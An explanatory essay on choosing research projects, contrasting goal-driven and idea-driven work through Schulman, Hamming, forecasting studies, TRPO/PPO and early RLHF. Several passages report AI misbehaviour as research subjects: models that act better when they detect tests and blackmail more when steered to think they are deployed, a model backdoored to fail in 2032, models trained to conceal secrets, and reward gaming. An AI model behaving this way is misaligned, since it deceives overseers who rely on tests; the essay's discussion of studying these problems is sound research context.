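# Goal-driven and idea-driven research: how to choose a project, in machine learning and in AI alignment

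## Two ways to choose a research project

Researchers choose projects in two broad ways. In goal-driven research, they pick a project because it would bring a specific, stated outcome closer. In idea-driven research, they pick a project because a technique, result or question looks promising, and work out its use later. Researchers have long exchanged advice about which approach serves them better, both in machine learning, which builds programs that learn from data, and in AI alignment, a smaller field that tries to make AI systems act as humans intend.

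Suppose a graduate student works on language models, which are neural networks that developers train on a vast body of human writing to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers test how a model behaves before releasing it, but a model that picks up signs of a test may behave better than it will in ordinary use. The student could start with this problem and aim for a model that acts the same way whether or not it detects a test. Some current models already act differently when they detect one, so the student can experiment on them and use any method that removes the difference.

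The student's other option starts with a tool, a new version of a sparse autoencoder that they already have running. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a model's internal activity using a few active components from a very large set. Researchers hope that a person can tell what each component stands for. The student would like to apply the new version to a recent model and see what they can learn. The results might show how the model stores facts, why it refuses some requests, or nothing of interest.

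Both projects belong to interpretability, which Anthropic's *Research* page describes as the study of how large language models work internally. They could use the same model, computers and even sparse autoencoder. But the reasons for starting them differ, so a colleague who asked in the first week what the work was for would hear a different answer about each.

### Schulman's two definitions

*An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (Schulman, 2020) describes the two approaches under these names. Schulman wrote it in December 2017 for the Fellows program at OpenAI, where he then worked, and posted it in January 2020. In his account, an idea-driven researcher follows one part of the literature, reads a paper that shows how to do X, thinks of a way to do X better, and starts a project to test it. A goal-driven researcher pictures an AI capability that does not exist yet and solves problems that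 bring it closer, trying existing methods first and then developing new ones that improve on them. One of Schulman's goals in graduate school was to have a simulated robot learn to run from scratch by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, scoring its actions and making high-scoring ones more likely.

Schulman added that the definitions overlap. Every subfield has goals, such as finding objects in images for object detection, and a better detector advances that goal wherever the idea for it came from. In that sense all research is goal-driven, and the term doesn't distinguish one kind of project from another. He therefore reserves it for research with a more specific goal than the whole subfield's. As a rule of thumb, goal-driven work is more like making X work for the first time than making X work better.

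The rule helps, but it leaves hard cases. In *Personal Research Goals*, Gordon (2020), then a doctoral student, thanks Schulman for putting into words a difference that had taken the first year and a half of the PhD to figure out. Gordon then lists some current goals. One is to develop more compression methods with provable guarantees, which is close to a description of a subfield. Another is to make the text game AI Dungeon 2 more coherent and more like a game. This goal at least involves a product that a person could play and judge, though it has the form "make X work better".

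Some goals are unsuitable for choosing a project because they concern only the researcher's career. The AI researcher Jason Wei recalls in *Practicing AI research* that he started out wanting as many conference acceptances as possible, and he blames this for some of his incremental work in 2021. Such a goal favours whichever project will publish soonest and gives no reason to prefer one outcome in the world to another.

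Schulman was thinking of new capabilities, but the distinction also applies to other outcomes, such as a model that nobody can trick into helping with a crime. The outcome only has to be specific enough to tell whether a project has brought it closer. Schulman recommends goal-driven research to most people and points them to an older lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who pressed scientists on why they were not working on the important problems in their fields.

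### Other names for the same choice

Alignment researchers tend to use other terms for this distinction. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview about his work at Anthropic, Ethan Perez describes working top-down, where he thinks of a problem and then an approach to it, and bottom-up, where he notices that a technique seems to be working and pursues it. In the comments, he uses the terms back-chaining and forward-chaining instead.

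The terms "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" come from expert systems, an older kind of AI program that solves problems by applying rules to a store of facts. Built In's *Forward Chaining vs. Backward Chaining* explains that these programs can reason forward from known facts until they reach a goal, or backward from the goal until they find facts that support it. The analogy to research is loose, because an expert system that chains forward stops when it reaches a goal, whereas a researcher who works forward may have no goal. Such researchers start with whatever they can try now and ask afterwards what it is good for.

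Working backward is closer to the original meaning of "backchaining". The researcher starts with a goal, works out what it requires, and chooses a project from there. Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, uses the word for planning on the largest scale. Its staff try to come up with an at least remotely plausible story of how the world escapes disaster from AI, then think about how to get there.

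*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, divides projects into focused and exploratory. This third pair of names only partly matches Schulman's, because the team sorts projects by how researchers make decisions during the work. In a focused project, they are guided by a proxy task, meaning a task they can test today that should track progress toward a goal they cannot test yet. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity. A student could reason backward to choose an area that matters, then explore it for two weeks with no task in mind. The team would call that exploratory, while Perez would call the choice of topic top-down and the rest bottom-up. Perez reports the same mixture in his own work on making models resist deliberate attacks.

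| Source | Starting from an outcome | Starting from a technique, result or question |
|---|---|---|
| Schulman | goal-driven | idea-driven |
| Perez | top-down, back-chaining | bottom-up, forward-chaining |
| Orthogonal | backchaining | |
| Google DeepMind | focused | exploratory |

### What "idea-driven" can cover

"Idea-driven" is the looser of Schulman's two terms, because people start from ideas in very different ways. He defines it as improving a published method. The task already exists, usually with a measure of success, and the researcher supplies a better way of doing it. Schulman recalls that when DeepMind presented DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games, many people started building better versions of its learning method for the same games.

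A researcher can take a new technique and try it on many tasks, as interpretability researchers did with sparse autoencoders. They used sparse autoencoders to build detectors that they hoped would work on unfamiliar data, to make models forget things, and to look for structure that nobody had predicted. Google DeepMind reports poor results for the detectors and the forgetting. The search for unpredicted structure went better, and researchers found, for instance, that models have internal signals for whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing.

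A project can start from curiosity about a phenomenon, without a task or technique in mind. Christina Lu, mentored by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, led a project that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The Assistant is the character that a chatbot presents to its users. According to Google DeepMind, the team tried various things for a month or two without a clear goal. Then they noticed that the main axis of variation in their data seemed to correspond to the Assistant character. They later asked practical questions, such as whether holding the model at the Assistant end of the axis would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules.

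An argument about one of these habits may not apply to the others. Schulman warns that researchers who read the same papers have similar ideas and duplicate each other's work. This is a serious problem for someone improving a recently published method, but hardly a problem for someone puzzled by a behaviour that nobody has written up.

### How a project starts and how people judge it

The reason for starting a project is also separate from how people later test it. In Google DeepMind's account of exploratory work, researchers first follow their curiosity, then use a proxy task to look for objective evidence that their insight is real. Correctly predicting the effect of a particular intervention can be enough.

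The student's project on models that detect tests has a real counterpart, whose history shows how much a project's start can differ from its test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team responded by using a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a tendency. They can compute one by comparing the activity that two contrasting prompts produce. When the team weakened the model's recognition of tests, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%.

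Google DeepMind presents the suppression of test awareness as a good example of a focused project, and derives it step by step from the need to evaluate future systems. But the team also reports that the work at Anthropic began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model then blackmailed more often in the test scenarios. The increase was convincing partly because nobody had aimed for it. The researchers could properly tune the steering vector to suppress test awareness, but if they had tuned it to produce blackmail, they would have learned very little from the increase.

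So a tidy chain of reasoning from goal to result is weak evidence about how the researchers chose the work. Work that began with a goal can also look idea-driven afterwards. Schulman spent the first half of his PhD on robots that could tie knots and fold clothes, a goal his adviser had set for the whole lab. The most influential product of the knot-tying project was his work on a subproblem, trajectory optimisation (computing a good path for a robot's movements). Anyone who counts successes for either style has to find out how each project began, which published papers often leave out.

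### Why alignment makes the choice harder

Schulman's goal of making a simulated robot run was easy to use for choosing projects, because anyone could watch the simulation and see whether the robot ran. Alignment has fewer goals that are this easy to check. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its team's job as understanding the risks of AI models and finding ways to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless. Few people object to that goal, but it is too broad to identify a specific project.

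People agree more easily on the stakes, even when their estimates of the danger differ widely. Transformer's early 2026 news article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. But even a 5% chance of extinction, Dalrymple's lowest figure, would still put AI among the largest threats people face.

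Much of the uncertainty about the path comes from a limit on the field's most familiar tool, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF scores a model's answers using people's judgements, so it depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, says one hard part of alignment is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, where nobody has a reliable answer to check against. Another is making sure that a model behaves well for reasons that will still hold in situations nobody can inspect. In November 2025, he thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. A year later, that looks less secure, because Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems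 without writing out its reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to read.

Nobody knows how hard the whole problem is, either. Hubinger borrows a scale of difficulty from his colleague Chris Olah that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP, an open question in computer science. He thinks the evidence so far has not ruled out Apollo-level difficulty. If the problem is more like the steam engine, researchers could solve most of it by fixing faults as they see them, but if it is more like Apollo, the faults that matter most may not have appeared yet. Hubinger lists, without ranking them, nine lines of work that he thinks the hard version needs, including interpretability.

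Public benchmarks already exist for some alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), as Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten such failures, and the agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. The humans had at most eight hours, very little time for research. Still, the result suggests that human judgement about what to work on will matter most where benchmarks are missing, as they are for overseeing systems that people cannot follow.

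Commercial pressure may not supply the missing feedback. An older introductory essay, *AI risk intro 2 solving the problem*, argues that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they will not be forced to confront the problem until it is too late. It gives this as one reason why the field has no consensus on how to tackle the problem, or even on which parts of it matter most. The systems that worry people most also do not exist yet. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind deals with that by choosing a stepping-stone goal, such as making models believe that nobody is testing them, and then a task he can study today. A student can choose a project by a goal like that, but would still have to judge whether reaching it would make advanced AI any safer, because no experiment on today's models can fully settle that question.

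## Asking which problems are important and open to attack

Schulman recommends a lecture that Richard Hamming gave at Bell Communications Research in March 1986, which a journal later published as *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008). Hamming had spent thirty years at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, where he did pioneering work on error-correcting codes. In the lecture, which is best known for a story about lunch, he tries to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions.

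### The questions at the chemistry table

Hamming used to eat with the physicists at Bell Labs, until the ones he most wanted to hear left after a Nobel Prize and a promotion. He moved to the chemists' table and asked them what the important problems of their field were. After a week or so, he asked which important problems they were working on. Some time later, he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work was not important and they did not expect it to lead to anything important, and after that he had to find somebody else to eat with.

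That autumn, McCall stopped Hamming in the hall and said he had thought about the question all summer. He had not changed his research, but he thought the exercise had been well worthwhile. A couple of months later McCall became head of his department, and he eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the other chemists again, and he thinks this is because they did not ask themselves what the important problems were.

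The story is weak evidence for that. McCall is one person, and a chemist willing to spend a summer thinking about a colleague's rude question might have done well anyway. Hamming also looked mainly at successes. In a 1995 version of the lecture, quoted in an annotated edition of *You And Your Research*, he advises people to study successes and not failures. So nobody knows how many scientists asked themselves the same question and still failed.

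People who pass the advice on usually shorten it to asking researchers what the biggest problems in their field are and why they are working on something else. The question can be worth considering even for someone who doesn't switch projects, although the short version sounds like an instruction to switch. McCall thought about it for a summer and found that well worthwhile, but he kept the project he had.

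### What makes an attack reasonable

The short version leaves out Hamming's condition that an important problem must have an attack, his word for a reasonable way to begin. "It's not the consequence that makes a problem important", he told the audience. While he was at Bell Labs, he says, nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He does not count them as important because nobody had an attack.

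Hamming's condition makes the advice less purely goal-driven than its reputation suggests. A chemist following it would not choose a problem only by imagining each one solved and comparing the results, because the choice also depends on the methods, instruments and data available now. A new technique can suddenly make a problem important, even though solving it is worth no more than before.

Hamming does not keep to his own definition. Soon afterwards he says that most great scientists have 10 to 20 important problems for which they are still looking for an attack, but by his definition a problem is not important until it has one. The two passages are compatible if a researcher chooses which problems to watch by their consequences, and starts on one when there is an attack. The first judgement is goal-driven, but the second depends on what the researcher can try now, as in idea-driven research.

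Hamming gives no rule for judging whether an attack is reasonable, and his own examples show how hard that can be to judge. His colleague Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wanted a good method of coding messages but did not know how to construct one, so he asked what the average random code would do. Hamming calls this an impossible question. Shannon proved that the average was arbitrarily good, so at least one good code had to exist. Hamming tells this as a story about courage, but a cautious colleague might have told Shannon beforehand that he had no reasonable attack.

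In a 1993 version of the lecture, Hamming gives Einstein as the opposite case. He says that Einstein spent most of his later life on a unified theory of physics and got no significant results, apparently because he started too early or had the wrong problem. Hamming admits that it is hard to know when to persist. Whether people call a persistent researcher stubborn or strong-willed depends on whether the researcher turns out to be right.

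### Problems that are too large or too small

Hamming thought that success could push scientists toward problems they had no way to start on. When Walter Brattain shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, he promised his colleagues that it would not affect him. Within a few weeks, according to Hamming, he could only work on great problems. Hamming believed that fame had ruined Shannon in the same way, because nothing small seemed worthy of following information theory. Such scientists, he said, stop planting "the little acorns from which the mighty oak trees grow" and try to get the big result at once. He recommended changing fields about every seven years, because a newcomer can start small again.

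Gwern Branwen, who edited the annotated edition, doubts part of this explanation. One of Hamming's examples was the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which he said had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. But the institute recruited people at the height of their fame, and scientists chosen at their peak will tend to do less well afterwards wherever they work. Branwen agrees that Shannon did his best work earlier, but thinks he did less later because tenure freed him from having to publish. The warning about problem size is still useful to people without prizes, because a student who has heard that only the biggest problems count can make the same mistake in the first year of a PhD.

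Hamming also had a habit of making small problems larger. He once had to solve a set of 28 equations about a Navy interceptor aircraft on a digital computer. His method gave correct answers, but he considered it crummy. Then he realised that everyone who owned an analog computer would search his report for flaws, and that he could use the job to show that a digital computer was better at the kind of work analog computers were used for. He worked out a better method for solving differential equations and ran the calculation again. The answers were the same, but other people could use the new method, which was known by his name for years.

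He later resolved never to solve an isolated problem again except as an example of a class. In this case he already had a way to attack the problem, and he made the work more consequential by changing what he was trying to produce. A researcher with a promising technique can do the same by asking what other problems it would solve.

### A worked example

Hamming's two conditions suggest a simple calculation: multiply the value of solving a problem by the chance that the attack will work. The numbers here are invented. Project A is worth 100 and has a 2% chance of success, so it scores 2. Project B is worth 10 and has a 40% chance, so it scores 4, and the researcher should choose B. The ranking depends heavily on the two percentages:

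| Chance that A works | Chance that B works | Score for A | Score for B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | 2 | 4 | B |
| 4% | 40% | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 5% | 40% | 5 | 4 | A |
| 2% | 15% | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| 0% | 40% | 0 | 4 | B |

The last row is Hamming's antigravity case, where no value is large enough to make up for having no attack. The third row is more worrying, because a researcher who believes A has a 5% chance when the true figure is 2% is off by only three percentage points and still chooses the wrong project. Experience is unlikely to correct the error. A hundred projects like A would produce, on average, five successes at 5% and two at 2%, and few people attempt even ten.

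A quick test can help a researcher choose between A and B more than a better guess would. Suppose A depends on one key step, which has a 10% chance of working. If the step works, A's chance of success rises to 20%, and if it fails, A is hopeless, so A's overall chance is still 2%. A researcher who tests the step first will move to A one time in ten, for a score of 20, and otherwise do B, for a score of 4. The average is 5.6, which beats doing B without the test as long as the time spent testing lowers the score by less than 1.6.

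Researchers need such tests because they are poor at predicting which ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 experts in natural language processing to compare pairs of research ideas from published papers and say which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of the 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. Taking only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the figure to 60%. Ideas with complicated mathematics often misled the experts.

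A language model the team trained on the results of past papers scored 64.4% on the same pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a small trained model scored 77.1% on a different, larger set, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without the training. A student could reasonably use such a model for a second opinion on project B. It would be less useful for project A, because these models learned from comparisons of methods on existing benchmarks, and an ambitious project may have no benchmark.

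The experts in Wen's study spent about nine minutes on each pair, and they were judging other people's ideas. People know more about their own projects, but they may also be too hopeful. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of medical trials how likely their own trials were to succeed (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*). For the 104 trials with known results, the average forecast was 59.6%, but only 43.3% succeeded. By a standard measure, the forecasts were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Only about one in six of the investigators they contacted replied, so the figures may not represent all of them.

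The investigators did have some ability to tell good trials from bad ones. When one trial succeeded and another failed, the successful one had the higher forecast about three-quarters of the time. This skill does not settle the choice between A and B, because everyone already agrees that B is more likely to work, and the researcher needs to know how much more likely. B stays ahead if optimism doubles both estimated chances, but A can overtake it if the researcher is optimistic only about A.

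### Can anyone judge importance in advance?

The values of 100 and 10 are guesses too. Hamming declined to define "significant" and told his audience that they knew what he meant. His own early judgements of people were mixed. Bill Pfann's department thought little of Pfann, but Hamming helped him with a way of purifying metals that turned out to be essential for transistors. However, Hamming would have fired Albert Clogston, who went on to invent an important cable.

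The evidence about finished papers is more systematic, and they should be easier to judge than projects that nobody has started. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), by the chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS machine learning conference, compared reviewers' scores with later citations. It found no correlation among accepted papers, but among 680 rejected papers traced to other outlets, higher scores went with more citations. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that accepted papers show no correlation because they all have fairly high scores, which leaves little variation to compare.

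More recent results are more favorable to reviewers. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, studied 126 papers submitted to the 2025 ICLR conference. The correlation between review scores and citations was 0.568, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Among accepted papers alone, it was 0.430. The sample is small and covers less than a year and a half of citations. Huang and Zhou also cite earlier work that found much weaker correlations for ICLR 2020, and a study of 8,586 accepted papers in which review scores had no relation to disruption, a measure of how far a paper redirects later work.

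Models can also predict citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to compare the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and period. When tested on papers published after those in its training data, it picked the more-cited paper about 83% of the time. But citations measure attention, and a model can do well by recognising popular topics. Such a model would be a bad guide to important problems that others have neglected.

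People can probably tell a value of 100 from a value of 10 more often than chance, but there is little reason to trust them to tell 100 from 60. A researcher with a specific goal can ask what people could do if the project succeeded that they cannot do now, which is a narrower question than whether the work will be important.

### Two alignment problems

One alignment problem that passes Hamming's test is getting a language model to reveal a secret it has learned to keep. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of models that researchers trained to hide particular information. The researchers know each secret, so they can score any method of extracting it. Several of their methods improved the success rate. They released the models and code, so a student could start this week. If the methods worked on ordinary models, developers could use them to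 check whether a model was concealing something.

A much harder problem is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, which published a report on the problem in 2021, considers it central to alignment. A solution would have very large consequences, but there is no obvious way to begin. If people cannot tell a true answer from a convincing false one, they cannot score a method by its answers. Anthropic counts eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise. By Hamming's definition, the general problem is not yet important for a researcher who has no attack on it.

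That conclusion is harder to accept for alignment than for antigravity. Bell Labs harmed nobody by not working on antigravity, so its physicists could wait for an attack to turn up. Alignment researchers may have a deadline. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If he is right, it is worth some people's time to look for an attack now instead of waiting for one.

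Christiano thinks ARC now has a plan of attack. The plan is to find mechanistic explanations of neural networks, meaning accounts of their internal calculations that are good enough to predict what they will do. ARC hopes to use these explanations to estimate the probability that a model will fail catastrophically, and then to train the model to lower that probability. For the plan to work, good explanations must exist, and finding them must not be much harder than training the model. Christiano thinks the first condition is very likely to hold, but gives the second less than even odds.

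The plan resembles project A in its stakes and odds. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he thinks its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%. He also expects that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would make it more like the version of A with an early test. Christiano leads the project and is recruiting for it, so the overconfidence of the medical investigators is a reason to discount his estimates.

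Opinions about a line of attack can also change quickly. A critic quoted in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argued that ARC would have to decide how to divide limited computing power among the things it wanted to explain, and that nobody knew how. ARC replied that its plan had become much more concrete over the past year and no longer seemed to need this step.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers could run it many times without seeing the failure. Jacob Hilton's team at ARC started small, with the general task of estimating the chance of very rare outputs in language models with only one to four layers. Hamming would probably have approved, since he thought some scientists failed because they didn't change a difficult problem into an easy one that was still important.

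The easier problem may no longer be important. *ARC's research agenda*, a critical review, finds the mathematics solid but the case that it will make AI safer unclear. *Research Hamming Questions*, a set of prompts based on the lunch-table story, compares this mistake to the craving for ice that some iron-deficient people develop, even though ice contains no iron. The secret-keeping models carry a similar risk. Researchers chose the secrets and can recognise them, so a method that finds them could still fail on knowledge that no human has.

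## Working backward from a goal to a first project

Someone who has chosen a goal still needs something to do in the first week. Schulman's definition of goal-driven research gives an outline: picture the outcome, try existing methods, then develop new ones that improve on them. His own projects supply the details, and together they suggest a procedure:

1. State the goal so that someone else could tell whether the project had reached it.
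2. List what reaching it would require.
3. Pick a requirement that nobody has met and that suits one's skills.
4. Find the smallest version of it on which existing methods can be tried.
5. Build something new only where those methods fail.
6. Check that the solution works on other problems too.

To state a goal, Schaeffer, a machine learning researcher, recommends starting with something people would like to know, prove or build. The goal is met when they have an answer, a proof or a working tool. One of Gordon's goals is to match the performance of the language model BERT from scratch, which is easy to check because BERT's scores are published.

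The student who wants a model to act the same whether or not it detects a test could list three requirements: pairs of situations that differ only in how much they look like tests, a way to measure whether the model has detected a test, and a way to stop that detection from changing its behavior. A student who is good at building datasets might start with the pairs. One who knows interpretability might start with the last requirement, trying an ordinary steering vector on one small model and one kind of clue that it is being tested. If that works, the student doesn't need to invent a new method yet and can try this one on other models and other tests.

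### From rope to a running robot

Schulman's adviser had chosen the goal of robots that tie knots and fold clothes, but Schulman formed his own opinion that the robots should learn from human demonstrations. He started with the smaller problem of getting a research robot called the PR2 to tie knots in rope. The need for trajectory optimisation only came up along the way, and that work probably outlasted the rest of the project because far more robots have to plan movements than tie knots.

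His best-known goal-driven project, the running robot, began with an interest in a technique. In the second half of his PhD he was drawn to reinforcement learning, then looked for a goal to apply it to. He chose the robot because the goal was concrete and the result would excite him. After some exploration he settled on policy gradient methods, which suited his strength in optimisation.

A policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does. Here it was a neural network that took in the positions and speeds of the robot's joints and output forces. A policy gradient method runs the policy with some randomness, finds which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. It is still difficult to decide how far to adjust the network each time and to work out which actions were responsible for the reward.

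If an adjustment to its policy is too large, a robot that could nearly walk may lose its balance, and its next batch of experience will be mostly about falling over. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, dealt with this by limiting how far the policy's action probabilities could move, on average, in one update. They tried the method, TRPO, on a pole-balancing problem and three simulated robots that moved in two dimensions: a swimmer, a hopper and a walker. TRPO solved all four. An older method, which put a fixed penalty on change instead of a fixed limit, did well on the pole and the swimmer but never got the hopper or the walker to move forward, so these small versions of the problem showed where existing methods stopped working.

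With a running robot, it is harder to tell which actions deserve credit, because a bad step may not cause a fall until a second later. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) used a second network to predict how much reward the robot would collect from its current position. Suppose the network predicts 50, the robot takes an action that earns 1, and the prediction from the new position is 52. If we ignore a small discount on future reward, the action went better than expected by 1 + 52 − 50 = 3.

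Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) estimates how good an action was by adding up these surprises from that moment on, giving later ones less weight. If each step's weight is 0.95 times the one before, a surprise ten steps later counts for about 60% and one a hundred steps later for less than 1%. Giving later surprises very little weight makes the estimate depend on predictions that may be wrong, while giving them nearly full weight makes it depend on real results, which are noisy because many other actions also affected them. The best settings were in between.

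A simulated humanoid with ten motors learned a fast, stable run using TRPO and GAE. It needed 5.8 days of simulated experience, which took about two hours on a 16-core machine. The reward was mostly for forward speed, with small penalties for effort and hard impacts and a small bonus for staying upright.

TRPO was still complicated to program. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) replaced its limit with a simpler rule. The new method, PPO, compares an action's new probability with its old one and gives the network no further credit for a helpful change beyond a set size, such as 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with the 20% limit averaged 0.82. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than acting at random. PPO also trained a humanoid to chase a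 moving target and to get up off the ground while being hit by cubes.

PPO's later uses had little to do with running. Mukherjee, who interned for a month at the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, notes that developers use variants of it to train frontier language models. Researchers also still work on trust regions, the older idea from TRPO of limiting how much each update can change the policy. *TROLL* (2025) applies them to language models.

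### Why Schulman passed over Q-learning

Schulman was getting his first results on locomotion when many other researchers turned to improving DQN, DeepMind's Atari system. He had already explored its learning method, Q-learning, and decided it was wrong for his robots, so he carried on.

Q-learning estimates how much future reward each available action will bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This suits Atari, where a joystick and one button allow at most 18 actions. But a robot's motor can apply any force within a range. As *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, DQN has one output for each possible action, so it would need infinitely many outputs to control the motor.

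A researcher could allow each motor only a few levels of force, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of motors. *Discrete linear-complexity reinforcement learning in continuous action spaces for Q-learning algorithms* (2018) points out that even two levels per motor give 2<sup>m</sup> actions for m motors. The ten-motor humanoid would then have 1,024 actions, which a computer can handle, but every motor would have to push fully one way or the other. With ten levels per motor, it would have ten billion actions.

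A way around the obstacle appeared in September 2015, when *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* described a method that kept the estimates of future reward but added a second network to choose the action, so it did not have to compare every possible action. The method worked on a range of continuous problems. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged this line of work but noted that its problems had far fewer dimensions than theirs. They also expected estimates of that kind to be too biased for their robots. Q-learning might still have produced a running robot in some other form, but the goal ruled out the form that everyone else was improving, and that was enough to decide what Schulman should do next.

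### What a goal is good for

Schulman uses this episode to support his main argument for goals, which is that they give a researcher a different perspective from everyone else's. A researcher with an unusual goal asks questions that others aren't asking and is less likely to duplicate their work. Mukherjee finds the same pattern in the biologist Sergey Ovchinnikov, who is known for unusually creative papers. Ovchinnikov explains that he wants a single model of protein evolution and keeps running into parts of the problem that he has to solve first. To extract a signal from related protein sequences, he needs to align them correctly, and to check the alignment he may need a model that predicts the protein's structure.

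The argument depends on having a goal that few others share. Several groups were working on continuous control in 2015, so a student who adopted that goal then would have had plenty of competition.

Schulman's second reason is motivation: a researcher can wake up and imagine the robot running, which helps when a project goes badly for months. Schulman also thinks goals suit teams, because several people can work on different parts of one problem, whereas idea-driven projects work best with one or two people. He offers no data for either claim, but the second is plausible for a goal with many separate requirements.

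A 10% improvement is also worth much more when it contributes to a larger goal than when it leads nowhere else. Schulman gives the example of the 2012 paper that used a neural network to classify the ImageNet collection of photographs. None of its components was radically new, but the researchers combined many small improvements, and the result surprised almost everyone.

Mukherjee illustrates how a goal affects a whole career with an example from one of Hamming's books. A drunken sailor who takes n random steps ends up, on average, about √n steps from where he started, but if something attracts him in one direction, he covers a distance proportional to n. After 10,000 steps, the random walker is about 100 steps away, while a walker who steps forward 55% of the time and back 45% is about 1,000 steps away. This is a good argument for having a direction, although a bias in the wrong direction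 would also take the walker ten times as far.

### Reaching the goal in an uninteresting way

Schulman warns against taking a goal too literally, because there is usually some way to get a specific result without anyone learning anything from it. For example, an engineer can make a simulated robot walk by programming its controller with rules for balancing and stepping, as most earlier work on learned locomotion did. Schulman avoided this because he wanted a method that would apply to other problems. He did adjust the robot's inputs and reward a little to get the first signs that the method was working, but he kept these changes simple and did not let them affect the algorithm.

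Schulman and colleagues then tested TRPO on seven Atari games, which they had not designed it for. One version of TRPO scored higher than DeepMind's early deep Q-learning system on four games and lower on three, sometimes by a lot. On Breakout, it scored 10.8 and DeepMind's system scored 168. They ran each game only once, so the small differences mean little. But TRPO, a method for robots, also learned Pong from raw images, which shows that it was more than a set of tricks for walking.

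The student with the test-detecting model could easily make the same mistake. If the model recognises tests because they all use the same implausible company name, the student can change the name, and the model's behaviour will probably become more consistent. A developer about to release that model should make the change, but it is worth little as research because the next model may recognise tests by some other detail.

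### Two alignment projects

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of what became RLHF. It presents the project as working backward from a goal, though published papers often tidy up how a project began. The goal was for reinforcement learning systems to do what people want even when nobody can write down a suitable reward. One of the paper's examples is a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer could reward something simple that the robot's sensors detect, but the robot might then maximise that reward without making anything a person would call scrambled eggs.

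They listed four requirements. The method had to work for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, be usable by non-experts, scale to large problems, and need little human time. Existing methods failed to meet different requirements. Learning from demonstrations does not work when a robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's, since nobody can show it what to do. Having a person score everything the system does would take far too long, because such systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so the researchers had to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude.

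Their solution was to show a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and ask which was better. A network called a reward predictor learned to give the preferred clip a higher total score, and the system trained on the predicted rewards. If the predictor gives the clips totals of a and b, it puts the chance that the person prefers the first at

e<sup>a</sup> / (e<sup>a</sup> + e<sup>b</sup>).

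A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the person's answers.

For the reinforcement learning itself, they used existing methods, including TRPO for the simulated robots. Schulman had developed TRPO to solve one problem, and other people could now try it on their own problems.

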